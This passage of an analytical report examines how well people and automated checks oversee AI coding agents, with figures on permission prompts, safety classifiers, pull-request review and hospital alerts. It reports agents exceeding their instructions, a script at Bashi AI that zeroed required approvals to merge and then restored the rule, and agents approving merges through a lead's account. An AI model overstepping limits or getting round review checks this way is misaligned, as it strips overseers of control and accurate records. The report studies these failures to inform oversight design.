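The comparison with plans is more informative, but it has a similar problem. Users often reject a plan to improve it, and Claude Code's menu offers "No, keep planning" for this purpose. The 39% rejection rate shows that many people engage with plans, but not that they should have rejected more commands.

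To find out how many dangerous commands people catch, somebody has to plant some, as Sarti and colleagues did with translation errors.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

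The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The full breakdown follows from the figures Anthropic published:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the tester would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone, so adding a person would have achieved very little in this study. The testers refused only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, well below their overall refusal rate, which suggests that those commands also looked more harmless to people.

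Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue would produce this decline in the testers' rate, and so would the prevalence effect, since a long run of harmless prompts teaches people to expect another. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

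The detection rate among working developers may differ from 13.6%. The testers weren't protecting their own files or their employer's database, and approving a bad command had no consequences for them. Anthropic was also testing a product it sells, and published the result in the announcement that made that product the default. Each person saw only one planted command, so the result could reflect a few people who are always careful or a larger group who are careful now and then.

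Other features of the study probably made the task easier than real work. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an agent's real mistakes often look like sensible steps. The testers also knew they were being evaluated.

People did much better in an experiment with a different kind of prompt. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its instructions, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 participants who reviewed each action separately blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond instructions.

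The few prompts in Yan's study described each action in plain language, and more than a third contained something to object to. Developers using a coding agent instead work through long sessions of technical commands, with very few dangerous requests. The two studies also used different people and different kinds of mistake, so they don't show how much each condition matters. They do suggest that a detection rate depends as much on the particular set of prompts as on the people reading them.

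Even if working developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would catch about 41%, less than half the classifier's share. The study's limits make the size of the gap uncertain, but they would have to be very severe to reverse it. Simon Willison, an independent software developer, agrees in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it still missed 11% of the commands. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

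### Harm in real sessions

In May and June 2026, Anthropic also collected real user sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

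Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm that was at least that severe and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind its systems flagged. Suppose they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of classifier sessions. Then 10,000 sessions of each kind would yield about six seriously harmful manual sessions (6.3% of 100) and about seven with the classifier (2.4% of 300), so the classifier would look slightly worse. If the systems flagged both kinds equally often, the classifier would look much better.

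Users also chose their own mode at the time, and those who chose the classifier may have had different projects or more experience, so the real sessions can't establish how much of the difference the classifier caused. They do show that serious harm gets past manual approval.

### The error rate that Anthropic accepted

A buyer who keeps the default accepts the classifier's mistakes. Anthropic published the classifier's error rates for three sets of actions: 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

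| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overstepping missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more dangerous actions, a tradeoff Anthropic judged worthwhile. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage avoids about 810 false alarms per 10,000 actions and misses about one more dangerous action. If dangerous actions are ten times rarer, it avoids about 7,800 false alarms for each extra miss.

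A false alarm usually does little harm, because the agent tries something else. But after 20 blocks in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve commands. At a false-alarm rate of 8.5%, a session would reach that limit after about 235 harmless actions, compared with about 5,000 at a rate of 0.4%.

The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic measured these rates, but it now usually runs on Sonnet 5. In later tests with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, Anthropic improved the classifier and reduced its miss rate on artificial attacks from 12% to 7%. Those attacks were deliberately malicious, so the 7% can't be compared directly with the 17%.

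In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. In an independent test, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a higher miss rate when requests did not make clear what the agent was allowed to do.

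Anthropic chose this balance between misses and false alarms for everyone who uses the default. Buyers can adjust it indirectly by listing the systems they trust, forbidding particular actions, requiring a person to approve others, or turning the classifier off. Most will probably never compare the 17% miss rate with the rate they would have accepted, because the software doesn't prompt them to.

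Anthropic says that whether 17% is acceptable depends on the alternative. The classifier is a large improvement for someone who had turned off all checks, but it may be a step backwards for someone who reads every command. When Anthropic made the classifier the default, it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

The break-even calculation supports that advice. Suppose it takes 15 seconds to read a command properly, a careful reader catches 70% of dangerous ones, and a dangerous command causes ten hours of repair work. Reading is worthwhile if more than about one in 1,700 of the commands that the classifier allows is dangerous. If the damage would take 200 hours to repair, the threshold is about one in 33,000. Both figures assume that the person keeps reading carefully. At a detection rate of 5%, like that of the testers after 50 prompts, reading is worthwhile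 in the 200-hour case only if more than about one in 2,400 allowed commands is dangerous.

### Interrupting instead of approving

Fewer approvals don't have to mean less oversight if users watch the agent and stop it when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, found some evidence of this. People with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Among those with around 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, typically about 45 seconds.)

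Anthropic thinks experienced users stop approving each step and instead monitor the work, intervening when needed. It therefore argues against rules that require a person to approve every action, because they could add friction without making anyone safer. The tester study, published six months later, strengthens that argument because a company could comply fully with such a rule and still miss most dangerous commands.

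It is less clear that interruptions provide the safety that approvals were supposed to provide. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

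Wu and colleagues also found no sign that developers who gave agents more freedom made up for it with closer review of individual actions or more safeguards, such as restricted access. These developers tended to approve more actions without close review and were no more likely to use safeguards.

Interrupting an agent works best when its mistakes develop slowly. A developer who sees an agent rewriting the wrong part of a program can stop it after a minute and lose only a minute's work, but a command that deletes a database or publishes a password may finish before anyone has read it.

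## Review of AI-written code before it is merged

Some of a coding agent's mistakes do no damage until its code goes into use, so a team has time to find them. Software teams usually keep their code in a shared repository, whose main branch holds the current version of the product. To change that version, a developer or agent opens a *pull request*, which shows the lines it would add and remove (the diff). Automated tests run on the proposed code, colleagues can comment on or approve it, and somebody *merges* it into the main branch.

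A test runs part of the program and compares the result with the expected one. For example, it might check that a 10% discount on a $50 order gives a price of $45. Tests take little effort to run, so developers can run them on every change, but they catch only the kinds of mistake that somebody wrote a test for.

### How a team's settings express its tolerance

GitHub, a widely used code-hosting service, lets a team block merging until a pull request meets certain conditions. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes the settings at Bashi AI, a London start-up that makes credit-analysis software. Every change to its main branch must pass a set of tests and receive one approval from an account other than the author's.

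Other settings determine how much that approval means:

- A team can name "code owners" whose approval is compulsory for certain files. It could require a security engineer to approve changes to the login system, while changes to the help pages merge on tests alone.
- GitHub can cancel an approval when the author adds new code. Without this setting, a reviewer can approve one version and the team can merge another.
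- A team can let administrators bypass the rules.
- Since September 2026, GitHub's AI reviewer, Copilot, has been able to give approvals that count towards the required number.

A team that requires only one approval and accepts Copilot's has decided that no person needs to read the code, even if its policy is to review every change.

The break-even calculation shows why a team might require human review for some changes and not others. Suppose 10% of an agent's pull requests contain a serious defect, and the tests stop 80% of those. About 2.2% of the changes that pass the tests still contain a serious defect. If a human review takes 30 minutes, catches half of these defects and saves 40 hours of later work for each one caught, it saves time overall only when more than 2.5% of the changes reviewed are defective. This team would therefore merge on tests alone. For payment code, where catching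 a defect might save 2,000 hours, the break-even rate falls to 0.05%, so the same team should require human review.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 50% of developers reported a policy of requiring additional human review for high-risk changes. Most (69%) said line-by-line review could not keep up with agent-generated code, and only 7% reviewed pull requests with a lot of AI-written code roughly the same way as other pull requests.

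### How much human review is visible in public projects

Anyone can see the comments and code changes on a public pull request, so researchers can look for signs that a person influenced the result. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) started with 11,048 closed pull requests that agents had submitted to popular GitHub projects. They removed those without human comments and examined a sample of the rest by hand, including 364 merged pull requests.

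Reviewers visibly shaped 56 of the 364 (15.4%). In half of these, a reviewer gave feedback and the agent revised its code, and in the other half, a reviewer changed the code directly. Another 20 (5.5%) had missing or ambiguous traces. The remaining 288 (79.1%) were merged with no visible feedback and revision, and no code from a reviewer.

| Agent | Merged pull requests in sample | Reviewer visibly involved |
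| --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot | 49 | 59.2% |
| Devin | 107 | 23.4% |
| Cursor | 33 | 3.0% |
| OpenAI Codex | 167 | 0.6% |
| Claude Code | 8 | 0% |

The overall figure depends heavily on which agents are in the sample. Without Codex, the share with visible involvement would be 28% instead of 15.4%. The table doesn't show that Codex writes better code than Copilot, because the agents worked in different projects. Peralta and colleagues think the differences partly reflect how strict those projects are. Claude Code had only eight merges, which is too few to say much about it.

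Visible reviewer involvement doesn't reliably show how carefully code was checked for bugs. A reviewer may have read the code carefully, found nothing wrong and left no visible record. Reviewers who did step in commonly dealt with missing tests, test configuration or the project's conventions, rather than with what the code was supposed to do.

Rejections are also a poor measure of errors. Of 353 rejected pull requests, only 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent. Another 31.2% were rejected for reasons such as duplicated work or inactivity, and 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection.

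*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that, averaged across projects, 34.5% of agent-written pull requests merged with no human review, compared with 30.5% of human-written ones. There was a larger difference in who did the reviewing. Most often, the only person who reviewed agent-written code was the one who had given the agent the task, and that person may have misunderstood the task in the same way as the agent.

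Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found less human review. In projects that received both human-written and agent-written pull requests, 71% of the agent-written ones had a recorded review, but 58% of those were reviewed only by AI. A person therefore left a recorded review on only about 30% of agent-written pull requests. The study pooled pull requests instead of averaging across projects, so busy projects counted for more. Maintainers may also have read code without leaving a comment.

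AI reviewers were nearly as dominant on code written by people, where they were the only reviewers on 53% of the reviewed pull requests. When people commented on an agent's code, 26% of their comments were instructions to an agent, compared with 1.6% on human-written code. So even when people are active on a project's pull requests, part of that activity can be directing the work rather than checking it.

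*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds of human review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers were more careful or that the code needed more fixing.

### What AI reviewers change

AI reviewers have made some reviews faster, but there is little evidence on whether fewer defects get through. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, analysed 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 public projects. They compared each project before it used generative AI reviewers, after it adopted reviewers that only comment on code, and after it adopted agents that can also look up other files and run tools.

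Projects that gradually adopted AI reviewers cut their review time from 8.5 days per 1,000 lines of changed code to 6.0. Those that moved rapidly to agents went from 10.4 days to 5.9. Review time did not change significantly in a third group, which had relied heavily on the earlier commenting tools.

The researchers measured quality by counting "review smells", signs that a review process may be weak. Examples include a pull request that changes more than 500 lines, one that waits more than two days for a decision, and an author who gets the same reviewer at least half the time. None of the three groups had significantly fewer reviews with a smell after adopting agents, and the group that had relied on the earlier tools had more.

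These smells are a poor measure of how many errors escape review. More than 80% of reviews had at least one before AI reviewers were introduced. The main increase was in repeated use of the same reviewer, which was present in 16% of human-only reviews and an average of 53% of reviews involving agents. A project that runs one AI reviewer on everything will produce this smell even if the reviewer is excellent. The result supports the conclusion that reviews became faster with no measured improvement in the process, but it doesn't show that more bugs reached users.

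The comments give a better idea of what people stopped doing. The fastest reviews involving agents were those that an agent started or that included several agents. In 75% to 95% of these, an agent inspected the change and posted a summary, and a person replied with one short comment. One person approved a bug fix without confirming that the bug existed, writing, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project merged it.

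Companies that sell AI reviewers present the lack of human comments as a success. Qodo, one such company, reported in 2025 that 80% of pull requests receive no human comments when AI review is on. The report drew on a survey of 609 developers. Teams that comment little may be more likely to buy the tool, so the figure doesn't show that the tool made human comments unnecessary. It also doesn't measure how many defects got through review.

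*From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) challenges the claim with data on pull requests written by AI agents. Among those that received comments but no formal decision from a reviewer, projects merged 45.2% of the 281 reviewed only by AI and 68.4% of the 1,176 reviewed only by people. In 60% of the 98 AI-reviewed pull requests that projects closed without merging, fewer than a third of the AI's comments raised an important problem, such as a crash or a security flaw.

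The researchers conclude that noisy comments contribute substantially to abandonment, but their study can't establish that because they didn't measure noise in the AI-reviewed pull requests that projects merged, which could have been just as noisy. Maintainers may also ignore a change they don't want, leaving the AI as its only reviewer. A low merge rate can also be good if the rejected code was bad. The finding about noise still matters to a buyer because a developer who has to read many unimportant comments may start skipping all of them.

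### Whether people find planted defects

Experiments with seeded errors can show how many defects reviewers miss, which merge rates can't. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code with a defect that the automated checks caught, or code with a silent defect that they missed.

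Participants readily recognised faulty code when the checks failed. They often missed silent defects, which pass the checks, and were often highly confident when they did. Some ran only general checks that could not have exposed the problem, and others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it. A failed check is itself a sign of a defect, so the comparison doesn't prove that a passed check makes people careless. But silent defects are the ones that matter at a merge gate, because the tests have already stopped the others. A reviewer's detection rate on all defects will therefore overstate what the reviewer adds after the tests.

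In earlier interviews with 12 regular AI users, some described checking AI work less as they gained experience. One reviewed an AI system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing well. Another paid closer attention again only after the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

Labelling code as AI-written may not make reviewers more careful. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) tested such a label on 447 Microsoft engineers. Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code, three of which contained bugs inserted on purpose. The label had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code or how many comments they left. However, they rated identical code as better, more readable and more secure when it supposedly came from a senior colleague.

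Some participants left no comments on code that contained bugs, so partway through the study the researchers began requiring at least one comment. A company could impose the same rule, but a reviewer can satisfy it with a remark about a variable name. The researchers also could not tell how many participants noticed the AI label. Nearly all the participants used AI to write code themselves, so the result may not hold where AI is less familiar.

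In an eye-tracking study, *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) showed 32 software practitioners human-written code with some sections falsely labelled as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled sections for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code, but their eye movements were no more thorough. The researchers had planted faults in the code but did not count how many each participant found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

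AI can also help reviewers by reviewing the code first. In an early experiment, Tufano and colleagues (*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, 2024) had 29 professional developers review programs with or without an AI-generated review to start from. Those with the AI review found more of the minor problems but not more of the serious ones. They tended to focus on the code the AI had flagged instead of searching the rest.

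AI reviewers have improved a great deal, but a person who checks only the AI's findings would still add less than one who searches independently. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 80% of serious defects and a person searching independently catches half of those it misses. Together they catch 90%. If the person checks only the AI's findings, the total can't exceed 80%, so at least twice as many defects get through. A person reviews the code in both cases, and the company's approval records look the same.

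### Amazon's disputed approval rule

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had tightened review after four serious incidents on its retail website in one week. One of them kept shoppers from checkout, account information and prices for six hours. According to the newspaper, junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

Amazon told Fortune (2026) that it does not require such approval, and in a blog post it called reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools false. The company said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributed the outage to systems that let an engineer's mistake spread too far, and said it had updated its internal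 guidance.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises Financial Times and CNBC reporting on internal documents that complicate the company's account. A document prepared for a meeting about the outages originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but the reference was removed before the meeting. Dave Treadwell, the executive in charge of Amazon's retail technology, wrote that the company had not fully established safeguards for generative AI. He planned to add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most critical parts of the shopping site.

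The documents support the claim that Amazon planned more checks on critical changes, but it is unclear from them whether it ever required senior approval for AI-assisted ones. There is better evidence of a change at Amazon's cloud division, AWS. After an outage in December 2025 that affected a cloud cost-tracking tool, Amazon said it had introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the live systems that customers use. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that Amazon didn't specify who counted as a peer or whether the rule covered access by AI agents. An Amazon employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let an AI agent resolve a problem without intervening, but Amazon denied that AI had caused the outage.

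A review rule limited to AI-written code would not have covered the retail incident Amazon describes, because the AI's mistake reached the website through a person's decision. A rule for all changes to critical systems would have, but the reviewer would still have needed to know that the wiki was out of date to catch the mistake.

Senior approval is also limited by how much time senior engineers have. If five engineers each submit four AI-assisted changes a day to one senior engineer, and each change takes 15 minutes to review, the senior engineer spends five hours a day reviewing. If the engineers' output doubles, the senior engineer must halve the time per change, delay some changes or approve some unread.

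### A start-up that moved from tests to approvals

Bashi AI shows what can happen to a review rule when a small team merges many pull requests. The company has three engineers, including its technical lead, Manji, who runs many Claude Code sessions in parallel. It merged 786 pull requests between 21 July and 16 October 2026. At least 84% of them either showed signs of an agent's work or came from Manji's account, where agents opened nearly all the pull requests.

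At first, the company relied mainly on tests. Its rules asked for a second person's approval, but administrators could merge without it and usually did. The company was preparing for an audit of how it protects clients' data, and wanted evidence that somebody other than the author had approved each change. It therefore extended the rule to administrators. The table leaves out routine updates by a bot:

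| Period | Merges | Passed the required tests first | Another account approved the final version first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 July to 27 September | 391 | 97% | 27% |
| 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 93% | 69% |
| From 3 October, main branch only | 263 | 100% | 100% |

By the last period, the company was fully following its written policy, but Manji found that for 71 of the 263 merges (27%), the only approval came from an AI agent using Manji's own GitHub account. GitHub recorded these as approvals by the technical lead. In 57 of the 71 merges, the code also carried marks showing that an agent had helped write it.

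Manji had made some of the decisions on these 71 changes personally and left others to the agents, but kept no record of which were which. One of the two engineers approved each of the other 192 merges. At least one of the engineers also used AI to read the code and draft reviews. That engineer described reading "a good part of the diff, but not every line", then checking the AI's findings and deciding whether to approve.

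The agents could also change the rules meant to limit them, because they worked through an administrator's account. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a pull request and restored the rule ten seconds later. On 1 October, while the company had suspended enforcement for urgent security work, another script misread the test results and wrongly recorded four merges as having passed.

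Reviewers requested changes on 5.2% of pull requests after 27 September, compared with 2.7% before. The median time from opening a pull request to merging it rose from 1 hour to nearly 22. Several other things changed in the same weeks, and Manji did not count defects that reached users, so we can't tell from the data whether the approvals made the product safer. Manji plans to give the agents their own accounts and require approval from a person's account. This would at least make the record accurate.

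### The case for dropping human review

Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that teams should stop requiring a person to approve most changes, because developers can wait days for a colleague to read their code, while AI agents can check every change immediately. A change would merge once it had passed security scans and style checks, met a minimum level of test coverage, and been approved by an AI reviewer that gave its reasoning. People would write precise requirements and deal with uncertain or high-stakes cases. They would still approve changes where the law requires a named person to be accountable, but Monperrus considers human approval wasteful for most bug fixes, updates and small features.

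The volume of changes makes this argument hard to dismiss. Anthropic reports merging more than 30,000 a day, as Manji notes. Reviewing each for ten minutes would take 5,000 hours a day, or about 625 people working full time. Anthropic says its engineers still review changes, but they check the intent of a change instead of reading every line. It now runs its automated tests after merging but before release. Its AI reviewers comment on nearly every internal pull request but do not approve them.

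Whether tests and AI reviewers can replace a human reviewer depends on the kind of defect. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments, each using five Python functions with one planted bug per function. Claude found all five textbook bugs every time, including a mistake in the leap-year rule. When the reviewer had to know a business convention that the code didn't mention, detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the AI model. A second AI reviewer may not help with such a bug, because it also lacks that information. Writing the convention down and testing for it would help, as would review by someone who already knows it.

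Both of Manji's engineers said that review mattered when they compared a change with something outside the diff, such as real financial data or unusual input values, and added little when they only read the code or confirmed what the tests had shown. In one case, an engineer ran an agent-built change five times and a test failed in three of the runs, although the official run had passed "by luck". A team that relied on that single result would have merged the change with the problem in it. The engineer found the problem by rerunning the test, which a team could also automate.

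## Hospital alerts that clinicians override

Hospitals used automated warnings long before coding agents existed, and researchers have spent more than two decades recording how clinicians respond to them. In these systems, software checks a doctor's drug orders, which is the reverse of a person reviewing an AI's work. The studies therefore show how people respond to a stream of flags, but not how well they check AI output. They are still useful to a buyer who relies on flags to direct reviewers' attention.

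Doctors in many hospitals prescribe through a *computerised order-entry system*, which works roughly as follows:

1. The doctor chooses a drug and enters a dose.
2. The software compares the order with the patient's record, including allergies, other drugs, age and kidney function.
3. If the order matches a rule in the software's drug database, an alert appears. It might warn that the patient is allergic to the drug, that the dose is too high or that two drugs interact dangerously.
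4. The doctor changes the order or *overrides* the alert, which means dismissing it and going ahead. Many systems ask for a reason, and one of the most common is "will monitor".

Most alerts that researchers have studied are interruptive, which means the doctor has to respond before continuing. Passive alerts appear on the screen but need no response.

The company that supplies the drug database largely determines how sensitive the alerts are, although hospitals can turn some off or limit them to serious risks. In *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017) found that a commercial system produced far more alerts than the hospital's older one, and that clinicians overrode far more of them. A supplier may prefer to warn too often because it could be blamed for a missing alert, while clinicians have to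 deal with the unnecessary ones.

### How often clinicians override alerts

Clinicians override an estimated 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts, according to *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), a review of 44 studies. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier review of 23 studies, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), covered more types of alert and found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%.

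Clinicians may have good reason to override an alert. The patient may have taken the drug before without trouble, or the doctor may already plan to manage the risk with blood tests. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. At the average override rate, clinicians would wrongly dismiss about 26 of every 1,000 alerts at the low end and more than 700 at the high end. A hospital can't tell from its override rate alone how many alerts its clinicians wrongly dismiss.

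Researchers often blame high override rates on *alert fatigue*, the idea that clinicians stop paying attention because they see too many irrelevant warnings, but rarely say how to tell whether it is present. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. Only three reviews reported whether overrides were appropriate.

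Ray and colleagues propose measuring how often clinicians respond appropriately to alerts when a system is new, then checking for a large and lasting fall in that rate. If the share of alerts deserving action that clinicians acted on was 60% in the first three months and 40% a year later, that would suggest fatigue, provided nothing else had changed. If it was 40% from the start, the cause might be badly written alerts or disagreement about the risk. Nobody has yet validated this measure.

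### Which overrides are mistakes

One study in the 2020 review covered 157,483 alerts that appeared as clinicians entered about two million drug orders for outpatients. Clinicians overrode 52.6% of the alerts. The researchers examined patients' records for 600 of the overrides and judged about 53% of them appropriate.

If those 600 were typical, clinicians wrongly overrode about a quarter of all the alerts. They accepted 47% of them. Even if every accepted alert was right, clinicians acted on only about two thirds of the alerts that deserved action.

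The averages hide large differences between types of alert:

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cheaper or preferred drug available | 85% | 57% |
| Unsuitable for patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| Unsuitable for patient's kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| Allergy | 77% | 92% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 60% | 12% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% |

Clinicians overrode allergy and kidney alerts at almost the same rate, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. If a hospital cut alerts by removing the types clinicians override most, it would lose kidney warnings along with allergy warnings.

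Ray and colleagues use this study to show why fatigue may not explain every bad override. Someone who clicks through everything would override all types of alert at a similar rate, but these clinicians overrode some types much more often than others. They may have underestimated drug interactions in particular. If so, showing fewer interaction alerts would help less than making clear how serious each interaction is, and could remove warnings that patients need.

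Whether an override is judged appropriate depends heavily on the criteria. Another study in the 2020 review covered the same years, 2009 to 2011, and also found that clinicians overrode about 60% of interaction alerts. Its researchers considered 68% of those overrides appropriate, compared with the 12% shown in the table. Reviewers within a study usually agreed with each other, but they were applying criteria their own team had chosen.

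Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, reports that clinicians in a study of inpatients at a teaching hospital with nearly 800 beds overrode almost three quarters of drug alerts over three years, compared with about half in the outpatient study. In the inpatient study, 40% of overrides were inappropriate, compared with about 47% in the outpatient study.

Alerts for some drugs are rarely relevant. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reviewed 382 alerts for 20 drugs and found that only 28, or 7.3%, were clinically relevant. The study chose these drugs because doctors often overrode their alerts, so the figure doesn't apply to all alerts at the hospital. But a doctor who prescribes them would have to read about 14 alerts to find one that matters. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding can become a habit under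 these conditions and cause clinicians to miss alerts that could prevent harm.

### What happens to patients

All five studies in the 2020 review that looked for adverse drug events (injuries caused by medication) linked inappropriate overrides to an increase in these events. One study followed 2,448 overridden alerts in six intensive care units. Reviewers judged 81.6% of the overrides appropriate. They found 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

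That is a sixfold difference in risk, but appropriate overrides were far more common. By these figures, about 74 events followed inappropriate overrides and about 55 followed appropriate ones. Even if clinicians had made no inappropriate overrides, more than 40% of the events could still have happened. The difference in risk may partly reflect differences in how sick the patients were.

Confirmed injuries seem to be much less common. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises an earlier intensive-care study of more than 47,000 overridden alerts. Most of the overrides were appropriate, and the researchers identified seven adverse drug events. Wong, Wright and colleagues found none after 43 overrides of alerts about drugs that patients should never take together. By the rule of three, the true rate of harm could still be as high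 as 7%.

Alerts may do little for patients if clinicians dismiss so many of them. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined seven randomised trials and one other study, covering 43,413 patients. Alerts roughly doubled the odds that clinicians would prescribe as intended, but the reduction in harmful interactions was not statistically significant. The results are compatible with anything from a 44% fall in the odds of harm to a 34% rise, so they don't show that the alerts are useless.

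*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies covering many kinds of alert, is more favourable. Prescribing improved in 84% of the studies, but most had design weaknesses. Eight of 13 randomised trials found a benefit, compared with 50 of 56 other studies. Interaction alerts improved prescribing in only five of ten studies, while checks for unusual doses did so in six of seven. Few of the studies measured patient outcomes.

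### The Epic sepsis score as a choice of threshold

Drug alerts mostly follow fixed rules. Hospitals also use statistical models that give each patient a risk score, and somebody has to choose the score that triggers an alert. One widely used model predicts *sepsis*, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of health-record software, released the first version in 2018. The model calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes.

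*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested that version on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, using a threshold of 6. The score reached the threshold in 6,971 stays (18%). Sepsis developed in 2,552 stays, of which the alerts caught 843 (33%) and missed 1,709. The positive predictive value, or share of alerts that were right, was 12%. Alerts on a random 18% of stays would have caught 18% of the cases, so the model did less than twice as well as chance.

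Doctors had already recognised many of the cases that the model caught. Only 183 of the patients it correctly identified had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 patients with an alert.

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. The company used billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to predict when doctors will notice sepsis, but an alert is meant to find cases they haven't noticed.

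Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. That threshold would suit a rapid-response team that wants to assess many patients, while a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Epic also said that each health system has to choose its own balance and that the model might have helped the 183 patients. Hospitals do have to make that choice, but the model missed 67% of cases at the low threshold and would have missed even more at a higher one.

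Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses a different kind of model and lets hospitals tune it to their own patients. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the first version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report these figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They tested the new version on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, each of which had tuned it.

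The new version was better everywhere, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one at the same sites. To compare the sites, the researchers found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases it could score:

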